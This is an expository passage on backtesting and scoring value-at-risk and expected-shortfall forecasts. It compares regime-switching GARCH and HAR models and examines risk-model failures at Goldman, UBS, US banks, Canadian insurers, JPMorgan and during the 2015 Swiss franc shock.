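LR = 2 ln[(1 − q₀)^n₀₀ q₀^n₀₁ (1 − q₁)^n₁₀ q₁^n₁₁] − 2 ln[(1 − q)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) q^(n₀₁+n₁₁)],

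and the threshold is again 3.84. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the number and independence of exceptions.

This test is weak because it compares only consecutive days. In the example, an exception has a 4.8% chance of being followed by another the next day, almost five times the average rate. But 2,000 days contain only about one such pair on average, and one pair among 20 exceptions gives a statistic of just 1.7.

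Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test uses more information. It takes a variable that equals 1 − p on days with an exception and −p on other days, and regresses it on a constant, its own last four values and the previous day's VaR forecast. If the model is right, all six coefficients are zero. The test can therefore detect exceptions that recur within a week or are more common when the VaR is low.

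### Scoring the forecasts

Pass-or-fail tests can't rank two models that both pass. Quantile loss can, because it measures how far each forecast was from the outcome. For a VaR of v and an actual loss of L, it equals

p(v − L) if L ≤ v, and (1 − p)(L − v) if L > v.

A small increase in v raises the score by p times that increase on each day without an exception and lowers it by 1 − p times that increase on each day with one. The average score is therefore lowest when exceptions occur with probability p, as they should. In the two-regime example, a VaR of 1.74% followed by a 3% fall scores 1.25, while the same VaR followed by an unchanged index scores 0.017. One such exception adds as much to the total score as about 72 unchanged days, so a handful of bad days can decide which model ranks first.

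No score of this kind exists for ES alone, but Fissler and Ziegel showed that VaR and ES can be scored together. With e for the forecast ES, the version that Ardia and colleagues use is

v/e + ln e − 1, plus (L − v)/(pe) on days with an exception.

If v is correct, the average score is lowest when e is the true ES. The score is also very noisy. Suppose returns follow the two-regime example with t emissions, and two forecasters both use the correct long-run VaR of 3.18%. One also uses the correct ES of 4.68%, while the other uses the 4.13% that normal emissions would imply. Their daily scores differ by 0.008 on average, but the standard deviation of the daily difference is about 0.7. The average difference would take over a century of daily returns to reach two standard errors.

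There are also direct tests of ES, and the supplement to *Robust Estimation of Markov-Switching GARCH Models* (2026) describes five. The oldest, by McNeil and Frey, takes the loss on each exception day, subtracts the forecast ES, divides by the forecast volatility and checks whether the average is zero. At the 1% level, a year of data gives this test only two or three observations.

Averaging the scores over many assets each day can reduce the noise. A Diebold-Mariano test then checks whether the average difference between two models' scores is zero. Even a small difference can produce a large test statistic if it is estimated precisely. In Chaudhary's euro-dollar forecasts, MS-GARCH reduced the typical volatility error by only 1.9% compared with single-regime GARCH, yet the statistic was 4.7, far above the 2.57 needed for significance at the 1% level.

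### One regime against two on 445 assets

Ardia and colleagues compared GARCH models with one and two regimes on 426 US stocks, 11 share indices and 8 exchange rates against the dollar. They used two variance equations. One was ordinary GARCH, and the other was the GJR model, which lets a fall raise volatility more than a rise of the same size:

Vₜ = ω + (α + γ·1[rₜ₋₁ < 0]) rₜ₋₁² + βVₜ₋₁.

The term in brackets is 1 after a fall and 0 otherwise. They combined each equation with four distributions (normal, skewed normal, t and skewed t) and with one or two regimes, which gave 16 specifications. They estimated each one by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods. The test covered 2,000 days.

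Kupiec's test never rejected the models with a skewed t distribution, whether they had one regime or two. The dynamic quantile test was much harder to pass. The table shows how often this test rejected the 1% VaR forecasts under Bayesian estimation, and its figures come from the working-paper version of the study. The stock figures allow for the number of tests, since about 21 of 426 correct models would otherwise fail by chance at the 5% level.

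| Model | Stocks: one regime | Stocks: two regimes | Indices (of 11): one | Indices: two | Currencies (of 8): one | Currencies: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 54% | 14% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| GARCH, skewed t | 24% | 18% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GJR, normal | 32% | 6% | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GJR, skewed t | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A second regime helps most when the rest of the model is simple. If the model already has heavy tails and responds more strongly to falls than to rises, adding a second regime still halves the rejections for stocks but makes no difference for indices or currencies.

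The one-day scores show a similar pattern. Switching clearly improved the forecasts for stocks. It was needed for indices only when the assumed distribution had thin tails, and was generally not needed for currencies. In the working-paper figures for stocks, switching improved the forecast of the whole distribution with either kind of tail, but the improvement in 1% quantile loss was significant only when both models had heavy tails.

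Ardia and colleagues also tried models in which the variance switches but the distribution keeps the same shape in both regimes. The results were similar but less significant, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from letting the variance switch. Bayesian estimation produced about as many rejections as maximum likelihood, but it improved the tail scores, especially for stocks and for single-regime models. A risk manager who uses a single-regime model can therefore still improve tail forecasts by averaging over uncertain parameters.

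### Why exchange rates gain so little

*Forecasting VaR and ES through Markov-switching GARCH models* (Hotta, Trucíos Maza and colleagues, 2024) compared common versions of MS-GARCH in simulations and on the euro, yen, Canadian dollar and Danish krone against the US dollar. The VaR and ES forecasts were robust to misspecifying how volatility switches, and they improved with larger samples.

Hotta and colleagues compare switching models with one another, while Ardia and colleagues compare them with models that have no switching. The results are compatible, because if switching adds little to the forecast of an exchange rate, getting its form wrong should do little harm. This may not hold for stocks, where switching adds more. Both studies also include the euro and the Danish krone. Denmark pegs the krone to the euro, so the two move almost identically against the dollar and provide little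 more evidence than one currency would.

Outliers may explain why currencies benefit so little. *Robust Estimation of Markov-Switching GARCH Models* simulates 500 series of 3,000 returns in which the volatile regime has a staying probability of 0.96. Without outliers, maximum likelihood with a normal distribution estimated this probability almost exactly. When 5% of the observations were large outliers, the average estimate fell to about 0.40. Using a t distribution instead reduced the error to 0.035, but that also failed when 10% were large outliers.

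Something similar seems to happen in actual exchange rates. For the euro, pound, yen and Swiss franc, the normal fits gave one regime a staying probability below 0.28 in both the first and the last estimation window. Such a regime lasts less than a day and a half on average, so it can make the tails heavier but is of little use for predicting a turbulent week. This matches an exploratory finding by Ardia and colleagues that switching seems to improve risk forecasts substantially only if at least one regime is highly persistent.

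Other currency studies report gains in forecasting volatility rather than rare losses. Klaassen's MS-GARCH explained more of the variation in measured variance than a single GARCH model. In Chaudhary's study, losses exceeded the 1% VaR only 0.54% of the time. Chaudhary considers this caution desirable, but the VaR was too high, so a bank using it would hold more capital than intended.

### How the benchmark changes the answer

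A second regime gives a model heavier tails as well as persistent changes in volatility, so adding one seems to help more when the one-regime model used for comparison has thin tails. In working-paper results from Ardia and colleagues, one-regime GARCH with t tails forecast the distribution of the next day's return significantly better than two-regime GARCH with normal tails for stocks, indices and currencies. For indices, even a one-regime GJR model with normal tails, which lets volatility respond differently to falls than to rises, beat two-regime GARCH with t tails, so the response to falls mattered more than the second regime.

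The study also used a tougher benchmark, a one-regime model with skewed t tails that limits how much a single outlier can raise volatility. The most flexible switching model still had significantly better 1% quantile losses and joint scores for stocks and indices. At the 5% level and over the whole distribution, the differences were not significant, and for currencies the one-regime model was slightly ahead. The 1% results are the study's best evidence that regimes help forecast rare equity losses, because the benchmark already accounts for heavy tails and isolated shocks.

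Other studies start from realised volatility, which measures a day's volatility from returns within the day, usually over five-minute intervals. The standard forecast is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a regression on realised volatility over the previous day, week and month:

xₜ = β₀ + β_d xₜ₋₁ + β_w x̄(last 5 days) + β_m x̄(last 22 days) + error,

where x is realised volatility or its logarithm. The three averages allow the effect of a shock to fade quickly at first and then slowly, much as in a long-memory model. A switching HAR model lets the coefficients depend on a hidden regime.

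*Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods*, from October 2025, compares a regime-switching model with an ordinary HAR model on data from 2014 to 2025. Unlike the HAR model, the switching model uses the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, and measures of intraday jumps and kurtosis. In a second comparison, both models forecast five days ahead from past realised volatility alone. The table shows the switching model's mean squared error relative to HAR.

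| Test period | Switching model has extra inputs | Both use realised volatility only |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to May 2018 | 8% lower | no difference |
| May 2018 to September 2020 | 2% higher | 4% lower |
| September 2020 to April 2025 | 11% lower | 2% lower |

The columns also cover different forecast horizons, so the extra inputs may not explain the whole gap. But adding these inputs to HAR without regimes cut its error by about 6% over the full period. According to the study, regime switching improves only marginally on that enlarged model.

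### Volatility a month ahead and losses tomorrow

The largest reported gains come at longer horizons. *Forecasting realised volatility using regime-switching models* (Ding, Kambouroudis and McMillan, 2025) compares ordinary regressions with Markov-switching models and with smooth-transition models, in which the coefficients change gradually with an observed variable. The study covers eight share indices from developed and emerging markets, with test forecasts from 2012 to 2021.

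Their most successful model was a switching HAR with time-varying transition probabilities. At the one-day horizon, its mean squared error was within about 2% of ordinary HAR's on all eight indices and lower on only three. It was 14% to 25% lower at one week and 29% to 46% lower at one month.

Some improvement at longer horizons makes sense, because those forecasts depend more on how quickly volatility returns to normal. But a jump from almost nothing to 46% is a reason for caution. If the monthly forecasts start on successive days, their target periods overlap, and each forecast error is known only when its month ends. A model that infers today's regime from errors not yet known would be using future data. Ding and colleagues say only that they changed the data frequency for longer horizons, which doesn't make clear how they handled this problem.

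Ardia and colleagues found no comparable improvement in longer-horizon risk forecasts. For stocks, some gains remained at five days, but most were gone at ten. For indices, models with one and two regimes performed about equally well at both horizons. For currencies, the one-regime model did better on 1% quantile loss. The ten-day comparison has little power, however, because 2,000 days contain only 200 separate ten-day periods, and losses should exceed an accurate 1% forecast in only about two of them.

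Better volatility forecasts don't guarantee better value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts. When Ding and colleagues turned their one-day volatility forecasts into VaR, all twelve models failed every test on all eight indices, at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels. Losses exceeded the 1% VaR on about 3% of days and the 5% VaR on more than 7%.

The excess VaR exceptions probably have little to do with regimes. The VaR formula multiplies forecast volatility by a normal quantile, which ignores heavy tails, and volatility measured during trading hours leaves out the overnight price changes that daily returns normally include. If actual volatility were 13% above the forecast, a normal distribution would give exceptions on 7.3% of days at the 5% level, close to the observed rate, but on only 2.0% of days at the 1% level. Heavy tails or uneven errors in the volatility forecasts would have to account for the remaining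 exceptions at the 1% level.

The models that forecast volatility best had slightly more exceptions. A simple autoregression on the previous day's volatility had a larger squared error than HAR on every index, yet its average exception rate at the 1% level was 2.9%, compared with 3.3% for HAR. At one month, the same autoregression passed Kupiec's test of the 5% VaR on six of the eight indices, while the switching HAR with time-varying probabilities passed on three. These pass rates conflict with Ding and colleagues' conclusion that switching HAR models do better in risk management at weekly and monthly horizons.

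### What the test period leaves out

Ardia and colleagues give 10 October 2008 as the start of their test period, although a chart in the same paper starts in December. Lehman Brothers had failed in September, so the first estimation window already included some of the most volatile days of the crisis. Because the models were tested only after this turbulence had entered the data, the results can't show whether a second regime estimated before the crisis would have limited the losses.

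The sample also makes the test easier. It includes only stocks that were in the S&P 500 in November 2016 and had at least 3,500 daily returns, which excludes any company that collapsed during the test. This affects one-regime and two-regime models alike, so it weakens the claim that a VaR was adequate more than the claim that one model beat another.

Part of the gain came from calmer markets after the crisis. The researchers tracked the advantage of two regimes over time for their most flexible specification. Two regimes were ahead throughout on 1% quantile loss and the joint scores, which depend most on extreme losses, and the advantage grew towards the end of the turbulent years from 2008 to 2012. They pulled ahead on 5% quantile loss and the forecast of the whole distribution only after 2012.

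They conjecture that the cause is the 1,500-day estimation window. Data from 2008 to 2012 still influenced the parameters through 2015, so a one-regime model had to use a single set of parameters for both the crisis and the calm that followed. A second regime let the forecasts adapt faster. This explanation fits Lamoureux and Lastrapes's argument about neglected shifts in variance.

The 2025 S&P 500 study adds a crisis that began during the test period. Its switching model with extra inputs beat HAR in the periods before and after COVID but did 2% worse in the period that contained the crash. The study suggests that the Markov model adapts too slowly to abrupt changes, but with only one such crash in the data, the difference could easily be chance.

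### Comparisons with machine learning

Recent studies do not clearly show whether regime models or machine learning forecast risk better. Lis and colleagues tested HAR, random forests, boosted decision trees and combinations of models on eleven US stocks, using data from 2000 to 2022. A naive forecast, which assumes volatility will not change, had the lowest average error at horizons of one, five and 22 days.

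The result depends heavily on the choice to forecast volatility estimates that each cover 252 trading days. Today's estimate and tomorrow's share all but one day of data, so repeating today's value is almost bound to work well. A risk manager setting tomorrow's VaR needs a measure that responds much faster. The comparison also includes no regime-switching forecaster. News sentiment from a language model improved on HAR in only two of 33 combinations of stock and horizon.

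*Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* directly compares a Markov model with other regime-switching methods, though only for forecasting volatility. One of these methods splits the past into segments, groups them by how volatility responded to the inputs, and uses boosted trees to recognise the current group. In the main comparison, it was about as accurate as the Markov model before and after COVID, and its squared error was 12% lower during the COVID period.

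The same method lost that advantage when the models had to forecast both volatility and the VIX ten days ahead, feeding each prediction into the next. Its squared error in the COVID period was about two and a half times that of ordinary HAR. The Markov model's error was 3% lower than HAR's, and another clustering method, which groups segments by their distributions, cut the error in half. The best machine-learning method changed with the horizon even within a single crisis, so a forecaster choosing one beforehand could have picked the worst.

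## Estimates from calm years and the losses of 2007 to 2009

Few banks used regime models during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, so their losses bear on such models only by analogy. Insurers that guaranteed the value of share funds offer a direct case, because a two-regime model was well known among the actuaries who measured that risk.

### Moves of 25 standard deviations

By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities hedge fund had lost 27% of its value that year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that under a normal distribution a loss of that size should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years, far less often than commentators' figure of once in 100,000 years. Even a loss of 8 standard deviations should occur less than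 once in the history of the universe.

Viniar did not say which model the fund used or what exactly had moved. Measuring a move in standard deviations does not assume a normal distribution. People make that assumption when they use the normal distribution to convert the measurement into a probability. In a footnote, Dowd and colleagues invited anyone who preferred heavy tails to do the calculation, but dismissed the issue because they thought moving the decimal point by a hundred places made no practical difference.

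In the two-regime example, a fall of 17.5% is 25 standard deviations in the calm regime and 8.75 in the turbulent regime. The table gives the chance of a fall at least that large in one day.

| Regime that day | Normal emissions | t emissions, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 3 × 10¹³⁷ | 1 in 520,000 |
| Turbulent | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 8,200 |

Using a t distribution raises the probability of a fall this large on a calm day by a factor of more than 10^130. In a two-regime model with t emissions, such a fall would happen about once in 150 years, which is rare but believable.

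Heavy tails do not explain several such days in a row. In the same model, the chance of an equally large fall the next day is about 1 in 9,000, so a pair should occur about once in 1.4 million years. More likely, the estimated standard deviation was far too low and stayed too low as the losses mounted. A regime model could have had the same problem. In the two-regime model with normal emissions, the standard deviation can't rise above 2.0%, even after a fall of 17.5%, so a second such fall the next day is a move of 8.9 standard deviations. In the GARCH model matched to the two-regime example, the first fall raises the next day's standard deviation to about 6%, so the second is a move of only 2.9 standard deviations.

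*WARNING* (2010) reconstructs the same month for an equity trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days. Using the strategy's volatility in 2006 and an assumed leverage of 8 to 1, the loss was 7 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce once in 6.4 billion years. If volatility had risen since 2006 by the ratio between the two regimes in the example, the loss would be 2.45 standard deviations, and even with normal tails it would occur once in 140 three-day periods. Economists usually blame the losses of that month on many funds selling similar positions at once, a danger that a year of quiet returns could not have revealed.

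A loss that is nearly impossible under a model is stronger evidence that the model is wrong than that the investor was unlucky. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to an earlier example, the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which at least two of its partners blamed on a 10-standard-deviation event. Suppose someone had initially put the probability that returns followed a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom at one in a million, and otherwise assumed they were normal. After such an event, the probability that returns were normal would be about one in ten trillion.

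The book compares a normal distribution only with a power law and doesn't consider a normal distribution with the wrong standard deviation. A loss of ten standard deviations in the calm regime is a loss of 3.5 standard deviations in the turbulent one. A loss that large occurs on one in 4,300 turbulent days if emissions are normal, and on one in 13,800 calm days if they follow a t distribution. A single such loss therefore isn't enough to tell whether the tail or the standard deviation was wrong.

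### UBS and the positions that VaR left out

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities backed by US mortgages. The bank published its explanation for shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated separately and confirmed that account in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

The largest source of loss was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO pools debt securities and divides the claims on the pool into layers. The top layer, called super senior, loses money only after losses have wiped out the layers below it. UBS held about $50 billion of these super senior claims before the crisis and wrote off $21.7 billion on them.

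Part of the problem was that UBS had based its VaR and stress tests on only five years of data, a period of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the shareholder report. Five years would be enough in the two-regime example, where about ten turbulent spells would begin in that time, but housing slumps are much rarer. If a slump had a 4% chance of beginning in any given year, 82% of five-year samples would not contain the start of one. A regime model fitted to such a sample would have had no data on slumps, and would probably have divided the good years into two regimes.

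But a longer sample would not have been enough, because no model of returns can correct a report that counts a risky position as riskless. The super senior claims were rated AAA, the highest credit rating, and UBS staff regarded them as "VaR neutral", so key internal risk reports left them out. Risk reports also showed positions net of hedges, even where the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. The write-downs came to more than 40% of the $50 billion, so a 4% hedge on the whole amount would have absorbed less than a tenth of them.

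The bank also assumed that it could sell its AAA-rated securities within a month at an acceptable price. It had discarded more severe stress settings as unrealistic, and most business lines had no limit on the face value of these positions. Cheap internal funding encouraged traders to build them up. UBS analysts published warnings about the subprime market from early 2007, although they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that no single factor explained the losses. Unrepresentative data made the risk figures too low, and the figures also omitted much of the risk because the bank had decided to treat these positions as safe.

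### How US banks' VaR performed

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses the daily trading results and 1% VaR forecasts of five large US banks. Three banks used standard historical simulation, which applies the market moves of each past day to today's positions and reads the VaR from the list of gains and losses. A fourth rescaled those moves to give more weight to recent volatility, and the fifth simulated returns from a fitted distribution. The banks used one to five years of market history, about three on average, and updated it with an average delay of about a month.

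The crisis period begins in June 2007. In the table, the "actual 1% loss" is the loss that a bank exceeded on 1% of days in the period.

| Bank | Exceptions before | Exceptions in crisis | Average VaR as share of actual 1% loss, before | The same, in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 184% | 62% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 227% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 180% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 349% | 30% |
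| 5 | – | 2.7% | – | 53% |

Before the crisis the VaRs were much too high, partly because the banks' trading results included fees and interest that the VaRs left out. During the crisis the VaRs were much too low. Over both periods together, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. Most of these models would therefore have passed a test that only counted exceptions, even though nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis.

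The two-regime example shows why historical simulation adjusts slowly. Suppose a bank uses the last 750 days, all calm, and the market then turns turbulent for a year. This is far longer than a typical turbulent spell in the example, but closer to what happened from 2007. The VaR starts at 1.63%, the 1% VaR of a calm market, and rises to only about 1.8% after 25 turbulent days, 2.3% after 60 and 3.8% after 250, because calm days still fill most of the window. The bank would have roughly 21 exceptions in that year instead of two or three. A regime filter with the correct parameters would raise the VaR to about 4.6% within days.

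The banks' VaRs were similarly slow to change. During the crisis, cycles shorter than 63 trading days accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the VaRs.

O'Brien and Szerszen fitted single-regime GARCH models to each bank's past trading results, refitting them on a moving two-year window. They did not test a regime-switching model. In the crisis the GARCH models also had too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own VaRs, and the exceptions did not cluster. In 2011 the economist Jon Danielsson, whom Ardia and colleagues quote in support of regime models, partly blamed the crisis on single-regime volatility models, because prices behave differently under stress. For these five banks, however, a single-regime model that updated daily would have improved on the banks' own VaRs. The more obvious fault in those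 VaRs was slow updating, which adding regimes would fix only if the bank also filtered new returns daily.

GARCH overreacted to large one-day losses, so its volatility forecasts were often too high afterwards. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried GARCH with a t distribution, which should suit banks 2 and 4, the two with the most extreme losses. For those banks, it produced lower VaRs and more exceptions than the normal version, because the heavier tail accounted for the extreme losses and the volatility forecast rose less. This is a real example of heavy-tailed emissions delaying the recognition of turbulence. Another model, which combined changing volatility with sudden jumps, had frequent and large exceptions because its estimates responded slowly.

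A regime model estimated before June 2007 would also have underestimated the size of the losses. At bank 2, the actual 1% loss was 59 times as large in the crisis as before it. A regime model's VaR can rise only to a limit that depends on the most turbulent regime in its estimation sample, so even a prompt switch to that regime would have left most of this increase uncovered.

The published version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O’Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), adds the years after the crisis, when the banks' VaRs were again too high. Historical simulation also produces this pattern, because crisis days stay in the window long after markets have calmed.

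Incentives may also have kept VaR low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that a fall in a bank's equity capital led to substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. They concluded that banks under-report trading risk when capital is scarce. A model that reacts slowly to changes in volatility could produce some of the same pattern without any intent to under-report, since trading losses reduce capital and often come when volatility is rising. If the under-reporting is deliberate, a better model alone would not fix it, because a bank that wants a low VaR can get one from a good model too.

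### Hardy's model and Canadian insurance guarantees

A segregated fund is a Canadian mutual fund with an insurer's guarantee on the money originally invested (Forsyth, Vetzal and Windcliff, 2002, *Hedging Segregated Fund Guarantees*). The guarantee typically applies after ten years or when the investor dies. If the fund is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, the insurer pays the difference. The insurer can therefore lose far more from a market that stays low for years than from one terrible day.

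In *A Regime-Switching Model of Long-Term Stock Returns*, Hardy (2001) proposed a two-regime model of monthly returns for this purpose, the regime-switching lognormal, and fitted it to the S&P 500 and the main Toronto share index. Hardy also derived formulas for the VaR and ES of a guarantee's cost. Hartman and Heaton (2010) credit the paper with making regime-switching models prominent among actuaries.

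Canadian practice was moving in the same direction. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries set up a task force on these guarantees in 1999, which recommended in August 2000 that actuaries measure their cost with stochastic models (Society of Actuaries, *CIA Task Force on Segregated Fund Investment Guarantees*, 2001). A further report in March 2002 set calibration criteria for the models. OSFI, the federal regulator, later revised how insurers should apply them (*Revised Guidance for Companies that Determine Segregated Fund Guarantee Capital Requirements*). An insurer could use its own model if the regulator approved it, so Hardy's model was influential but not compulsory. In the United States, the American Academy of Actuaries favoured the Canadian approach and recommended basing capital on the average of the worst outcomes.

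Freeland, Hardy and Till (2009), in *Assessing Regime Switching Equity Return Models*, tested how well such models had anticipated 2008. Using parameters estimated from S&P 500 returns between January 1956 and September 2004, they forecast the next 51 months, to the end of 2008. One dollar invested at the start of the forecast period was worth 88 cents by the end, including dividends. The table gives the chance of a result at least that bad under each model.

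| Model | Chance of the actual result or worse |
|---|---|
| Regime-switching GARCH | 6.2% |
| Two-regime lognormal (Hardy's model) | 5.7% |
| One-regime lognormal | 3.4% |
| One-regime GARCH | 3.0% |
| Mixture with regimes drawn afresh each month | 1.4% |
| Two-regime lognormal with market recovery | 0.7% |

A result with a 5.7% chance should occur in about one such period in 18, so it is only weak evidence against Hardy's model. The margin over the one-regime lognormal is also too small to prove that regimes help, since the comparison uses only one outcome.

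The two models at the bottom also have two regimes. In the mixture, the probability of each regime is the same every month, regardless of the previous month's regime. Bad months therefore don't tend to follow one another as they do under a persistent regime. This may be why the model gave a long decline such a low probability, although its variance equations also differ from Hardy's. The recovery model raises the average return after a fall, so prices tend to rebound. Its poor result points to an assumption about the mean, which is separate from how long regimes last or how heavy their tails are.

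Normal-looking residuals did not guarantee a cautious forecast either. Freeland and colleagues checked whether each model's residuals (the returns it left unexplained) looked normal, especially in skewness and kurtosis. Hardy's model came closest. Regime-switching GARCH was furthest from normal, yet it gave the 2008 outcome the highest probability.

The test also understates how bad 2008 was for many guarantees, because the 51 months began with more than three years of gains. The index lost 37% in 2008 with dividends included. A customer who invested in September 2004 was 12% below the original amount at the end of 2008, but one who invested at the end of 2007 took the full 37% loss. In the two-regime example, with zero average returns, the chance of losing at least 37% within a year is only about 0.6%. The example uses illustrative parameters, not Hardy's estimates, but it shows that a model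 can look adequate over 51 months and still leave an insurer exposed to large losses on its newest contracts.

### Manulife and the unhedged guarantees

Manulife, Canada's largest life insurer, had sold many guarantees on share funds and left most of them unhedged. As share prices fell in 2008, the reserves and capital it needed for those guarantees rose sharply. It reported a loss for the fourth quarter and raised new capital.

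An insurer that has sold an unhedged guarantee loses money when the market falls, whichever model it uses. The model affects how much capital the insurer has set aside, and perhaps whether it sells the guarantee. The exposure therefore directly caused the losses, but a bad model could have contributed to the shortage of capital.

The 51-month test suggests that a calibrated two-regime model could have left little capital shortage on contracts sold in 2004. Under Hardy's model, the actual outcome was slightly better than the 5th percentile, so an insurer that held capital against the average of the worst 5% of outcomes would have prepared for a larger decline than the one that occurred. The case for blaming the model is stronger for contracts sold near the market's peak. Determining how much the model mattered at Manulife would require the parameters the company used, the dates of its contracts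 and the safety margin in its capital.

Capital rules also weakened the case for hedging. According to a speaker in the Society of Actuaries' *RECORD, Volume 28, No 1*, the Canadian standard gave up to 50% credit for hedging. Suppose a guarantee needed $100 of capital and a hedge removed 90% of the risk. The insurer would pay for the whole hedge but could reduce its capital by at most $50. Some discount is reasonable because hedges are imperfect, but this one made keeping the risk relatively cheap.

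Most of the guarantees were not due for years, so the immediate strain was on insurers' capital rather than their cash. An insurer without enough capital could not wait for prices to recover and would have to raise money while its shares were cheap, even if it never paid out much on the guarantees. On 28 October 2008 OSFI, the Canadian regulator, changed the capital requirements for insurers with approved models.

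### A formula error at JPMorgan in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. These are contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The office exceeded its VaR limit that January. At the end of the month it began using a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach.

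Staff copied data by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the model. One formula was meant to divide the change in estimated default rates by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct figure was 18% and the spreadsheet gave 9%. In a normal model with zero mean, halving the estimated volatility means that losses exceed the 1% VaR on 12% of days. Using more years of data, heavier tails or another regime would not have corrected the formula.

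Governance was also a problem. The model's developer worked for the office whose limit was at stake, and the bank's reviewers approved the model without adequate testing. The bank returned to the old model in May, after it had built most of the position.

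## Sudden regime changes since 2015: currency pegs, volatility funds and margin models

Banks and insurers in 2007 to 2009 could have found falling markets in older data, but years of returns under a currency peg may contain no trace of the next regime. In other cases, the new regime comes partly from how traders and their risk models react to a loss, which a model of past returns also misses.

### The end of the Swiss franc floor

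From 6 September 2011 to 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 Swiss francs (Zurbrügg, 2015, *After the minimum exchange rate*). The SNB announced the end of this policy at 9:30 GMT on the last day, and the franc rose by more than 30% within minutes, according to Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018). It then gave back part of the gain. On the European Central Bank's daily reference rate, the euro fell from 1.201 francs to 1.028, a log return of −15.55%.

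Currency brokers let clients hold positions much larger than their deposits. At 1.028 francs per euro, a client whose euros were worth more than about seven times the deposit had lost all of it and owed the broker money. *Individual investors lose more than $400 million on bad Swiss currency bets* (Gandel, 2015) reports that clients owed $225 million to FXCM, the largest online currency broker for individuals in the United States. Interactive Brokers faced losses of $120 million and IG Group nearly $50 million, and the British arm of Alpari was insolvent. FXCM needed $300 million in emergency financing. It later raised its figure for what clients owed to $276 million, according to Finance Magnates' *FXCM Q4 Earnings Rise 19% with Full Year Results Down 5% YoY*. A month before these losses, FXCM's chief executive had said that clients wanted leverage because "currencies don't move that much".

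Three days after the announcement, Danielsson (2015) applied six standard methods to the exchange rate in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, estimating each on 1,000 days of data. The table uses the column's accompanying figures, published by Models and Risk (2015) under the same title. Extreme value theory, in the last row, fits a distribution to the largest losses only.

| Method | 1% VaR for 15 January | 1% VaR for 19 January | Implied frequency of the 15 January move |
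|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.40% | 1.49% | – |
| Moving average, normal | 1.14% | 1.62% | once in 3 × 10²¹⁷ years |
| Exponentially weighted average, normal | 0.16% | 8.94% | too rare to compute |
| GARCH, normal | 0.17% | 12.3% | too rare to compute |
| GARCH, Student's t | 0.21% | 21.8% | once in 14 million years |
| Extreme value theory | 1.39% | 1.59% | once in 109 years |

(The column itself gives 2.1 million years for GARCH with t tails. The difference hardly matters.)

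The methods that react fastest gave the lowest VaRs, because the rate had scarcely moved for weeks. The fall was about 230 standard deviations by the exponentially weighted estimate. The slower methods look better mainly because their 1,000-day window reaches back to early 2011, before the floor existed. With a 500-day window, which covers only the floor years, the VaR from historical simulation halves to 0.68%.

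Danielsson calls the once-a-century estimate from extreme value theory "somewhat reasonable", but it depends heavily on the data window. The other windows give unbelievable estimates of once in 4,880 years with the 500-day window and once in 2,790 years with 1,000 days ending in December 2012.

Danielsson is equally worried by the forecasts for 19 January. The fall had already closed the gap between the pegged rate and the market price, so that gap could not cause another jump. A VaR forecast of 12% or 22% implies that the jump was typical of the franc on an ordinary turbulent day, but the rate moved by 1.49% the day after the jump.

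### What a regime model would have forecast

None of the six methods has hidden regimes. A simple two-regime model can test whether they would have helped. Its standard deviation is 0.07% on three quarters of days and 0.40% on the rest. The overall standard deviation is then 0.21%, the same as in the last 500 days of the floor, and the quiet regime resembles the floor's final weeks.

With normal emissions, the one-day 1% VaR of this model cannot exceed 0.93%. The fall of 15 January is 39 standard deviations even in the more volatile regime. Student's t emissions with 4 degrees of freedom make such a fall far less improbable, but it should still happen only about once in 49,000 years. The model would also have underestimated risk the next day, when GARCH overestimated it. Its VaR would have risen to its ceiling, and the 1.49% move would still have been a second exception.

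Adding more regimes would not have changed this. A regime that never occurred during the sample adds nothing to the likelihood, so the data contain no information about its spread, and the estimated probability of entering it is zero. The data only weakly support that estimate. The floor lasted about 860 trading days, and a floor with a constant 0.35% chance of ending each day would last that long one time in twenty. The returns were therefore compatible with anything from a permanent floor to one expected to last little more than a year.

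Even an analyst who knew that the peg might be abandoned could have reported a low VaR, for example if the chance was 0.1% a day, or once in four years, and everyone agreed that the euro would then fall by 15.55%.

| | Floor assumed permanent | 0.1% daily chance of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 1% | 0.70% | 0.72% |
| ES at 1% | 0.86% | 2.35% |

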